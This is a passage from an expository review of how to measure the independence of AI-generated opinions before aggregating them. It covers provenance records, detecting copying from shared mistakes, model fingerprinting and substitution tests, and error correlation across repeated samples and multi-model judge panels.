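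Neither kind of record shows how far to discount D. A and D share a source, but the correlation between their errors also depends on how each reads the accounts, so an aggregator has to estimate that correlation separately.

An aggregator that runs its own agents can compile the record from its logs. With outside agents, it relies on what their operators declare, and an operator can name the wrong model or list a document that the agent never opened. A digital signature would prove who made a declaration but not that it is true.

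A truthful record can show that two AI opinions share a source, but it can't prove they are independent, because it may omit a common cause that nobody knew about.

Using records to set weights also gives people a reason to hide their sources. Suppose ten agents read the same article, and the aggregator gives them one vote to share. Each honest agent then has a tenth of a vote, while an agent that leaves the article out of its record gets a full vote. The aggregator could remove this advantage by treating all agents with incomplete records as one group, but that would also group honest agents whose operators keep poor records, and it would not stop an operator from inventing a separate source. Bara leaves open how to design rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their sources.

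Some people have good reasons to keep their sources secret. A journalist, for example, may want to show that two reports come from different informants without naming either. Bara suggests using cryptographic proofs to show that two lists of sources do not overlap without revealing the lists. Such a proof would cover only listed sources, so it would not reveal that both reports relied on an informant missing from both lists.

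### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Past answers can reveal an undeclared connection between sources. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed a way to find websites that copy one another's data without saying so. A question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones, so two well-informed sources will often agree on the right answer but seldom choose the same wrong one by chance.

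Take two voices that answer questions with one right option and four wrong ones. Each is right 80% of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the four wrong options, so it chooses any particular wrong option 5% of the time. If the voices are independent, the probabilities for each question are:

- both right: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- same wrong answer: 4 × 0.05² = 0.01
- different answers: 1 − 0.64 − 0.01 = 0.35

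Now suppose one voice copies the other on 80% of questions, and the two answer independently on the rest. A copied answer is right 80% of the time, so the probabilities become:

- both right: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768
- same wrong answer: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.162
- different answers: 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07

Dividing the second set by the first gives the likelihood ratio for copying.

| Result on one question | Independent | Copying | Odds of copying multiplied by |
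|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.162 | 16.2 |
| Different answers | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is about as strong evidence of copying as 15 shared right answers. Suppose the aggregator starts with a 20% probability that one voice copies the other, and the two give the same answer to nine questions out of ten. If all nine shared answers are right, the probability of copying rises only to 21%. If seven are right and two are wrong, it rises to 98%, even though the rate of agreement is the same.

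A shared mistake is even stronger evidence of copying when there are more ways to be wrong. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example about state capitals, with 50 possible wrong answers. There, sharing one wrong capital multiplies the odds of copying by about 49, while sharing a right one multiplies them by about 1.01.

The calculation does not show which source copied the other, but an aggregator may not need to know that to avoid counting them twice. The calculation also does not require direct copying. Dong and colleagues point out that two sources that both copy a third will also share many mistakes. Two agents that run on the same model may do so too, even if they never communicate.

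Independent voices can share a mistake because it is common. Dong and colleagues mention out-of-date values and values close to the truth as examples. If 70% of each voice's errors fall on one popular misconception and 10% on each of the other three wrong options, sharing the misconception multiplies the odds of copying by only 5.9, while sharing one of the rarer errors multiplies them by 40.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method also has little evidence to use when the original source is very accurate. If a voice copies 80% of its answers from a source that is right 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of copying no mistakes in 100 questions.

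Dong and colleagues applied a version of their method to 877 online bookshops that listed computer science books and their authors. Of the 2,916 pairs of shops that had at least ten books in common, it flagged 508 as probably dependent. Discounting copied lists and allowing for differences in accuracy and spelling raised the share of correct author lists from 71% to 89%. The researchers checked the combined lists against the covers of 100 books, but this did not test whether the flagged shops had copied.

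They also simulated parties that wanted to spread a false answer among 25 other sources. When the false sources gave identical answers to everything, even 1,000 of them could not change a single result. But four were enough when one of them was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of its answers and chose the rest at random. Changing five results this way took more than 700 sources. Someone who wants an aggregator to accept one particular wrong answer may therefore succeed by answering most other questions honestly.

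### When the majority decides what counts as a mistake

Counting shared mistakes requires knowing which answers are wrong, but people combine opinions because they don't already know all the correct answers. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate which sources depend on each other, discount those sources, and choose the most likely answers. They then use those answers to estimate dependence again, and repeat the process.

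In one of their examples, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five researchers. The fourth and fifth sources copied the third, with a few changes. These three sources agree on a wrong employer for three of the researchers, so a majority vote gets those three wrong.

The first and second sources also agree on three employers, and the method initially gives an 87% probability that they are dependent. It gives 99% for each pair among the last three sources. After discounting the probable copies, it corrects two of the three wrong answers. It now correctly counts all the answers shared by the first and second sources as right, so the probability that they are dependent falls to 18%. The probability for the other three sources stays at 97% or more.

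Dong and colleagues warned that the process can also go wrong at the first vote. A source with many copies may win, and the source and its copies then appear to share only true answers. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found the same circularity when combining answers from language models. If a dependent group forms the majority, the method treats its answers as true, so its members appear to share no mistakes and are not discounted.

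Suppose six agents always give the same answer, which is right on 60 of 100 questions, and three independent agents are each right on 80. The six win every majority vote, so an aggregator that treats the majority answer as correct counts no mistakes among them. On the 40 questions the six get wrong, any two of the independent agents are both right about 26 times, and the aggregator counts these right answers as shared mistakes. That is more than chance would predict, even given how often the aggregator marks each independent agent wrong, so it flags the independent agents as possible copies and misses the six actual copies.

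Labelled questions avoid this problem because the majority does not decide which answers are right. In the earlier example with four wrong options, the two voices would share an average of 3.2 mistakes on 20 labelled questions if one copied the other, and 0.2 if they were independent. A few such questions can therefore expose heavy copying, unless the voices make almost no mistakes.

### Grouping voices by how often they agree

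Without labelled questions, an aggregator can group agents that often give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. Berti-Equille takes the share of questions on which two agents agree, subtracts the share on which they disagree, and treats the agents as dependent if the result is at least 0.5, which means they agree on at least 75% of the questions both answered.

The test used 13 agents and 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Six agents ran on Llama 3.2, four on Qwen 2.5, and one each on Mistral, Phi 3.5 and Gemma 2. Agents with the same base model differed in other ways, since some had personas such as "expert" or "skeptic", some looked up documents, and some took the most common of five answers. Even so, the groups that Berti-Equille found from agreement alone matched the base-model families exactly.

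Agreement can also reveal that a group of agents shares a model when their records don't show it. Berti-Equille added agents that all gave the same wrong answer to each question in ARC, a set of school science questions, without disclosing that they belonged together. The combined answer was right about 72% of the time when the discount was based on agreement, and about 46% when it was based on shared mistakes.

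The disadvantage is that accurate voices also agree. On questions with four options, two independent voices that are each right with probability p, and whose errors fall evenly on the wrong options, agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²/3

Two independent agents that are each right 80% of the time agree on 65% of questions, which is below the 75% threshold for the aggregator to treat them as copies. Above about 86% accuracy, their agreement passes that threshold. On SciQ, another set of science questions, every one of Berti-Equille's agents was right at least 92% of the time. The aggregator would put agents that accurate in one group even if they were independent.

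Raising the threshold would group fewer accurate voices by mistake, but it would also split some real groups. When Berti-Equille required agreement on at least 85% of the MMLU questions, the strongest Qwen agent was no longer grouped with the rest of its family. Using harder questions may work better. Two independent voices with 60% accuracy agree on only 41% of four-option questions, so a pair that agrees on 80% stands out.

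### Identifying the model behind a voice

Comparing past answers requires many questions that all the voices have answered. But an aggregator that can send a voice new questions may need only a few replies to identify the model that produced them. Researchers call this *fingerprinting*, and an aggregator can use it to check the model named in a provenance record.

In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) compare an unknown service with a list of candidate models. An auxiliary model first writes a question about the service's subject, such as how to choose between products with different advantages. Plain factual questions would get nearly the same answer from every model, while a request for a poem might get a different answer from the same model each time.

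Each candidate then answers the question, continues the service's answer from points partway through, and responds to a follow-up question that the service also receives. The method chooses the candidate whose text is most similar to the service's in meaning and in short runs of words.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 hidden models under 18 sets of instructions, with 27 candidates to choose from. It identified the right model 80.6% of the time with three opening questions, compared with 56% to 66% with a single question. Each test took six queries to the service and 405 to the candidates, and cost about four cents in total on average. LLMmap, an earlier method that uses eight fixed questions, identified the right model 36.6% of the time.

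An aggregator may need to identify the model behind each of two services to tell whether they share one. If the identification errors are independent, it will get both right only about 65% of the time.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, makes it harder to identify the original model. Li and colleagues tested two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, each with six settings, and identified the original in eight of the 12 tests. Rewording may interfere more, as it did with Armstrong's classifier, because the method relies partly on exact phrases.

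The method can also fail if the service sends different questions to different models, or if the right model is not on the list of candidates. It can reject every candidate when the top two scores are nearly equal, but requiring a larger gap also rejects more correct matches.

### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Checking whether a service runs one named model is easier than searching a list of models for a match, especially if you can run the named model yourself. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) send a service 200 requests and use their own copy of the model it claims to run to calculate how improbable each answer is. An answer from another model is more likely to contain words that the claimed model would rarely produce.

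This is difficult because honest services run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Such settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely at that temperature and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

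On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers also simulated services that secretly took 10% of their answers from another model, using 16 combinations of models and request settings. The detection rate was about 99% or higher in half of these combinations.

The test almost never detected substitution by the previous release of the claimed model when that release ran on the developer's own platform and gave long answers. Even when it supplied a quarter of the answers, the detection rate was at most 7%. This matters a great deal to a customer who has paid for the newer model, but it may matter less to an aggregator, because two close releases probably share many errors.

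The method requires the model's parameters (weights), so outsiders cannot use it to check claims about a model whose developer keeps them private. It can also wrongly flag an honest service. One service ran the claimed model but added its own instructions to every request, and the method flagged it in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% of tests with long ones.

Earlier tests had more trouble distinguishing substitution from honest differences in settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that sends 100 prompts to a service and has the reference model answer each prompt 100 times. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of the reference answers. Another test, model equality testing, compares samples of text from the service and the reference model. It does not need the weights,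 so an aggregator could in principle use it to compare two services directly. But after Mei and colleagues set the thresholds to allow for honest differences in settings, neither test detected 10% substitution with 200 requests.

### Tracing one model to another

Two services may run different models with a common ancestor, because companies often fine-tune an existing model and release it under a new name. To look for such connections, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, take four programming prompts and make four altered versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. They then collect ten answers to each original and altered prompt, or 200 answers from each model.

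A program converts the answers to embeddings and measures how each alteration changes a model's average answer. It subtracts the average change across all the alterations, leaving the part specific to each one. If one model derives from another, the same swapped letters should tend to change their answers in similar ways.

Han and colleagues tested 13 original models against 149 others, including fine-tuned versions, versions compressed to use less memory, and unrelated models. A derived model scored higher than an unrelated one in about 78% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated models, the test correctly flagged 40% of the derived ones.

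This test is therefore much better at revealing that one model derives from the other than at ruling it out. A flag multiplies the odds of derivation by about 40, while no flag multiplies them by 0.6/0.99, or about 0.61. If the aggregator starts with a 50% probability of derivation, a flag raises it to 98% and no flag lowers it to 38%.

Access to the weights helps here too. In the same comparison, a method that examines a model's internal workings found 63% of the derived models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) proposes another method based on outputs alone, which found between 32% and 37%. The paper also notes a large gap between methods with access to a model's internals and those without it.

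Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, obtained better results with a simpler test. They send the same random prompts to a model and its possible descendant, and count how often both answers begin with the same token (a word or piece of a word). They then check whether these matches are more frequent than matches between the possible descendant and a set of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the connections they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of the real connections. These results are not directly comparable with those of Han and colleagues, because all the models were small (at most four billion parameters) and the 90% to 95% figure depends on the mix of related and unrelated pairs tested.

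Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning or deliberate attempts to disguise a model's origin can erase the similarities their test relies on. They also warn that two models trained on similar data may resemble each other even if neither derives from the other. Such a match would be a false alarm for someone enforcing a licence, but it may be a useful warning for an aggregator, because models that learned from the same data may make the same mistakes.

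## Estimating what many copies of one model can add

An aggregator that has traced several opinions to one model still has to decide how much weight to give them together. Counting them as one opinion wastes some information, because some of the model's errors vary randomly from run to run, and averaging many runs removes these. But counting each run as an independent opinion can be a much larger mistake, because other errors repeat across runs, and averaging doesn't remove those. The value of the extra copies depends on what share of the model's errors are random.

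### Many readings of one document

Bara works this out for numerical estimates. Suppose several agents read one memo to estimate a company's revenue. The figure in the memo differs from the true revenue by an error with variance σ², and each agent adds a reading error with variance ν². Reader i therefore reports

R_i = true revenue + memo error + reading error of i

Now average m of these reports. The memo error is the same in all of them, so it survives in full. If the reading errors are independent, their average has variance ν²/m. The average report therefore misses the true revenue with variance σ² + ν²/m. Precision is one divided by the variance:

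precision = 1/(σ² + ν²/m)

As m grows, ν²/m shrinks towards zero and the precision approaches 1/σ², which is what a single perfect reader would achieve.

Copies of one model are unlikely to misread independently. Let γ (gamma) be the correlation between two readers' errors on the same memo. Each reading error then has a part that all the readers share, with variance γν², and a part private to that reader, with variance (1 − γ)ν². Only the private part averages out:

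variance of the average = σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m

The ceiling on precision falls from 1/σ² to 1/(σ² + γν²), because a mistake that every copy makes is as bad for the aggregator as a mistake in the memo.

For one small language model, Bara estimated σ² = 2,519, ν² = 5,108 and γ = 0.719. The memo is therefore typically off by about 50, and a reader adds an error of about 71. The table gives the typical error (the standard deviation) of the average report.

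| Reports | Separate memos, independent reading errors | One memo, independent reading errors | One memo, γ = 0.719 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| 4 | 44 | 62 | 81 |
| 32 | 15 | 52 | 79 |
| No limit | 0 | 50 | 79 |

Under the effective-number formula, independent readers of one memo together count as at most 3.0 reports from separate memos, no matter how many readers there are. If γ is 0.719, the limit is 1.2.

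The spread of the reports does not reveal the error they share. Under these values, 32 reports on one memo would differ from their average by about 38. Someone who treated that spread as the error of each report would divide it by √32 and conclude that the average was accurate to within about 7, when its typical error is 79. To estimate γ, an aggregator needs documents whose correct reading it already knows. It can then compare how far repeated readings scatter around each other with how far they scatter around the correct reading. In Bara's data, the variance of the readings around each other was 28% of their variance around the correct reading, which leaves 72% for the errors they share.

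### Thirty-two reports on one memo

Bara tested these predictions on invented companies whose true revenues averaged 500, with a standard deviation of 100. Each memo gave one business segment's revenue directly, a second segment's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth on the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total, which the memo never stated. The figures in each memo added up exactly, so any reading error was the model's own. Bara used 100 companies to estimate the variances and γ, then tested the predictions on 300 others.

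With one report per company, an aggregator that treated all reports as independent produced 95% intervals that contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, its intervals had become much narrower and contained the true revenue only 26.3% of the time. Its typical error was then 5.5 times as large as it estimated.

Bara's figures also imply that its estimates got worse, with the typical error rising from about 63 to about 84. The aggregator gave substantial weight to its prior knowledge that revenues average 500 when it had one report, but almost none when it had 32. Overconfidence in copies can therefore make the answer itself less accurate, because other information gets too little weight.

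Accounting for the shared memo removed most of the problem. An aggregator that did this but assumed independent reading errors had coverage (the share of intervals that contained the truth) between 85% and 94%. When it also allowed for γ, coverage stayed between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of reports. Its typical error fell from about 63 with one report to about 59 with 32, so the other 31 reports helped only slightly.

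In a second test, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. When all 16 came from one memo, the aggregator that assumed independence had 40.0% coverage. When each report had its own memo, the gap between the aggregators disappeared and the typical error was only 23.5. The same model wrote the reports in both cases. It tended to repeat its mistake when it read the same memo again, but its mistakes on separate memos largely averaged out. They would not have done so if the model had a strong bias in one direction on every memo. Bara did find a small average bias, but correcting it made no material difference.

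Bara fixed the design of both tests before collecting the evaluation data. The correction for γ was exploratory. It was already part of the theory, but Bara decided to test it only after seeing the simpler correction fail. Bara estimated γ from the 100 separate companies, which reduces the risk that the correction merely fits the test data. The correction also predicted how the error of the average would shrink as reports were added, to within the margin of error at all six report counts. The version that assumed independent reading errors failed at every count above one.

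The value 0.719 describes one small model doing one kind of arithmetic, so an aggregator should not use it for other tasks. The model also failed a preset check of how informative its reports were, and Bara traced the failure to unreliable arithmetic. A model that calculates better would have a smaller ν², so the memo's own error would account for more of the ceiling.

### Where repeated voting levels off

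Voting is the usual way to combine copies when the answer is a choice rather than a number. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that self-consistency, a voting method introduced in 2022, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. The paper also cites later work in which voting helped less as the model's single answers became more accurate.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's point about easy and difficult problems also applies to samples from one model, except that when there are many possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as samples accumulate, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over six alternatives, at 10% each, a large vote will almost always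 be right, but if they all fall on one alternative, it will almost always be wrong.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) estimated this limit in *Best-of-∞* by collecting at least 80 answers from each model to each question. The table shows two of the 11 models they tested. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, MATH500 is another set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

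| Test | GPT-OSS-20B, one answer | GPT-OSS-20B, limit of voting | Qwen3-30B, one answer | Qwen3-30B, limit of voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 90.0% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| MATH500 | 92.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

Extra copies of GPT-OSS-20B helped a lot on AIME, where even a model that is often wrong may rarely give the same wrong number twice. But unlimited copies of Qwen3-30B would raise the score on GPQA Diamond by only 1.2 points. AIME has just 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 points.

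Most of the benefit of repeated sampling comes from the first few samples. Komiyama and colleagues stop sampling a question once the leading answer is clearly ahead. On MATH500, this method averaged three samples per question and was as accurate as always taking ten. It reduces the computation voting needs but cannot raise the limit on voting's accuracy.

Voting can raise average accuracy while making a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond. Voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, and of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average still rose because some questions gained as much as 70 points. Bahuguna predicted in advance that at least a third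 of questions would lose accuracy, and confirmed this on 151 questions not used to form the prediction.

Other recent studies show how little extra calls can add when repeated calls to a model mostly agree. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found that using seven calls instead of one did not significantly improve accuracy for any of four models. The calls agreed with each other at 0.886 to 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but single calls agreed with human scorers at only 0.56 to 0.75. There was little random variation to average out, and the calls shared most of their disagreements with the humans. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a majority vote of three Gemini runs scored 77.4, while an ordinary single call scored 78.5. At least two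 of the three runs often misread the video in the same way, such as by counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots.

A few extra runs can still help. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had language models judge pieces of text three times each, and the majority rating was more accurate than a single run was on average. For two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the majority rating beat even the best of the three runs. Always taking the model's most probable output also removes the variation between runs, but it made the ratings less accurate.

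### Errors that every sample repeats

Voting can't correct an error that appears in every sample, so it matters how common such errors are and whether better models make fewer of them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Errors that voting can't correct therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

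Such errors also make disagreement between samples an unreliable warning sign. Tan and colleagues tested a method that groups samples by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of error. Given one right and one wrong answer, it identified the wrong one 82% to 92% of the time when the error varied between samples, but only 36% to 54% of the time, no better than guessing, when the error was self-consistent.

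Near-unanimity may be weak evidence even from a large model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question. The largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the GPQA Diamond results, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when told to reason step by step, reached 80% agreement less often, and 28% of its consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller check on Claude models, the error rate among consistent answers was 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. An aggregator therefore has to measure the value of high agreement as evidence separately for each model and type of question.

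The students wrote their own prompts, which is some evidence that the errors did not come from one choice of wording. For 28% of the questions, every student who asked GPT-4.1 got a consistent wrong answer. But on average only two or three students tried each question, and Ding suspects that a few answer keys are wrong.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fixed preference for one answer on each question could by itself explain agreement on wrong answers. They estimated each model's preferences from some of its runs, simulated independent votes from them, and compared the result with other runs. For five open-weight models on two tests, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 answers were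 the ones Ding had analysed, so the remaining agreement may come from differences between the students' set-ups. Letting preferences vary from run to run more than accounted for it.

Samples can therefore be independent draws from a model without being conditionally independent, because they share the model's preference on each question. A few dozen samples are enough to identify that preference, and further samples only confirm it.

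### Personas, prompts and temperature

Developers often try to make copies more independent by giving them different roles, different instructions or a higher temperature. A lower correlation between the copies' errors doesn't by itself show that this has worked, because the correlation also falls when each copy becomes noisier. Suppose a higher temperature doubles the private part of the reading error in the memo example and leaves the shared part unchanged. γ falls from 0.72 to 0.56 because the shared part is now a smaller fraction of the total. But the typical error of a single report rises from 87 to 95, and the ceiling stays where it was because γν² has not changed.

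Something similar may happen with personas. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), where models judged which stories were alike, the errors of personas with more distinctive viewpoints were 19% less correlated than those of another set. The distinctive personas also gained more from voting, but they were less accurate individually, and the two sets ended with similar accuracy, at 75.3% and 76.0%.

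*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert and had them decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The correlation between two roles' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, depending on the pair and the dataset. The skeptic sometimes erred on different claims from the other two, but the correlation between the advocate's and the expert's errors was at least 0.67 on every dataset. The effective-number formula, applied to the average correlation for each dataset, makes the three roles worth between 1.1 and 1.4 independent voices. Some of the correlation may come from discussion, because the copies read one another's arguments before giving their final verdicts.

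Ji also used an automated search to rewrite the roles' prompts. The best rewrite raised accuracy on 120 new claims from 53.3% to 59.2%, although the gain was not statistically reliable once Ji allowed for the seven alternatives tested. The panel had previously abstained on all seven of the claims that this rewrite fixed. The 49 claims it still got wrong were also wrong under every other set of prompts, so a vote among the rewritten panels could not have done better than the best one alone.

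Different strategies did not help on harder mathematics either. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had gpt-oss-120b attempt each of 50 olympiad-level problems eight times. When all eight attempts used the same prompt, voting on their answers solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Three mixtures of prompts, which told some attempts to start from small cases or work backwards, solved 40, 40 and 38. Runs with identical prompts varied between 34 and 42, so these differences could easily be chance. A prompt that told the model to write code initially solved 41 problems, but solved 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated the test.

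Roles can also do harm. In *MARS* (2025), reviewers with personas such as "conservative" and "aggressive" brought almost no improvement over plain copies, and the aggressive reviewers often criticised correct answers, which could lead the system to change them. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, varying the request did slightly better than repeating it. Voting over three identical requests changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points across four models, while voting over three different forms of request raised it by 0.19 to 1.11 points. However, those figures came from only 30 items, and a test on 93 more did not establish any benefit.

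Temperature has to be high enough for the samples to differ, but further increases seem to add little. In Nitarach's tests, voting solved 38 problems at a temperature of 0.5, 40 at 0.8 and 37 at 1.2, all within the range of results from identical runs at 1.0. The results of Ji's panel changed by at most two percentage points between temperatures of 0 and 1 on two datasets, though with a single run at each setting. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) used repeated samples to find contradictory sentences in documents. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 often made the models pick out more sentences, but the extra ones rarely helped.

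Variation is more promising when it changes whatever causes the repeated mistake. Ding found one such cause by shuffling the options on 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same option in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Both models also tended to avoid whatever was listed as option D. Fifty samples with the options in one order all share that bias against the same answer. Shuffling the options spreads the bias over different answers, so a vote could partly cancel it. Ding did not test such a vote, and the models were less accurate with the shuffled orders than with the original one.

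Shuffling doesn't correct a mistake that comes from the model's knowledge, but a different model may not make the same mistake. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

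## Measuring the independence of a panel of different models

Someone combining AI opinions can try to make errors cancel by replacing copies of one model with models from several companies. This helps only if the models tend to be wrong on different questions. Having different makers doesn't guarantee that, but it can be checked by comparing the models' errors on questions with known answers.

### From labelled questions to an effective number

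The aggregator gives every judge the same labelled questions and marks each answer right or wrong. It then computes the error correlation for each pair of judges and converts the average correlation into an effective number of voices. Finally, it compares the panel's majority vote with that of a simulated panel whose members are just as accurate but err independently.

Suppose judges A, B and C answer 20 questions, and each gets six wrong:

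| Questions | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4–5 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 6 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 7 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 8–9 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 10–20 | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Two independent judges who are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong on 9% of questions. A and B are both wrong on five of the 20, or 25%, so their error correlation is

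ρ = (0.25 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.76

A and C share four mistakes, which gives 0.52, and B and C share three, which gives 0.29. The average across all three pairs is 0.52, so the effective number of voices is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.52), or about 1.5.

If two judges have different error rates, e₁ and e₂, the formula becomes

ρ = [P(both wrong) − e₁e₂] / √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

To simulate an independent panel, a program draws each judge's answer separately at that judge's own error rate, takes the majority and repeats this thousands of times. For three judges who are each 70% accurate, Condorcet's formula gives the independent panel's accuracy, 78%, without a simulation. The real panel is right on 14 of the 20 questions, or 70%, no better than any one of its members.

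Twenty questions are too few for a reliable estimate. If A and B had shared one fewer mistake, their correlation would have been 0.52 instead of 0.76. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli found that the effective number settled after about 200 to 300 questions.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli applied this procedure to nine judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The items came from four datasets, with 1,000 from each. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. For these three datasets, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. In RewardBench, the judges picked the better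 of two responses.

| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The judges averaged about 68% on MNLI. Nine independent judges of that accuracy would reach about 87% by majority vote on yes-or-no questions, and they can do better with three options because their wrong votes split between two labels. The real panel barely beat its best member on MNLI and did worse than its best member on the other datasets. An aggregator would need labelled questions to identify the best member.

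Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it would be if the judges were independent. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, while the simulation produced fewer than one such item.

Adding judges raised the effective number only slightly, from an average of 1.96 for panels of five to 2.18 for all nine. The limit under the effective-number formula is about 2.6. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

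Choosing judges from different families did not make them independent. The average correlation was 0.44 for the two pairs from the same company and 0.39 for the others, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Two pairs are too few to measure the effect of a shared developer well, but the correlations across companies are high regardless. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the effective number of independent judges was 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for panels of seven. The strongest judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

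Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 hardly changed these results. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. More complex ways of combining the same votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

### Whether the shared errors are errors

Many MNLI items are ambiguous, and at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000. Among the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 22 had a "correct" label that fewer than half of the annotators had chosen, and on average 35% of annotators agreed with the panel. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. But the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 clearer items, and it was lowest on RewardBench, where the right answers do not depend on a vote among annotators. Ambiguity can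 explain some of the correlation, but probably not most of it.

Kohli also estimated that human panels have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice the figure for the models. This comparison favours people for two reasons. First, Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from a pool of 100, and ten colleagues with the same training might err together more often than annotators drawn this way. Second, the answer key is the annotators' own most common answer, so on a two-option question a majority of annotators can never be marked wrong, even if they share a misconception, whereas a majority of models can.

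To allow for hard questions, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the annotators disagreed, and simulated each judge using its own error rates in each group. This accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94% on MNLI, and using ten groups raised that to 13.5%. But a question can be easy for people and hard for every model, and human disagreement would not reveal it.

### More judges and newer models

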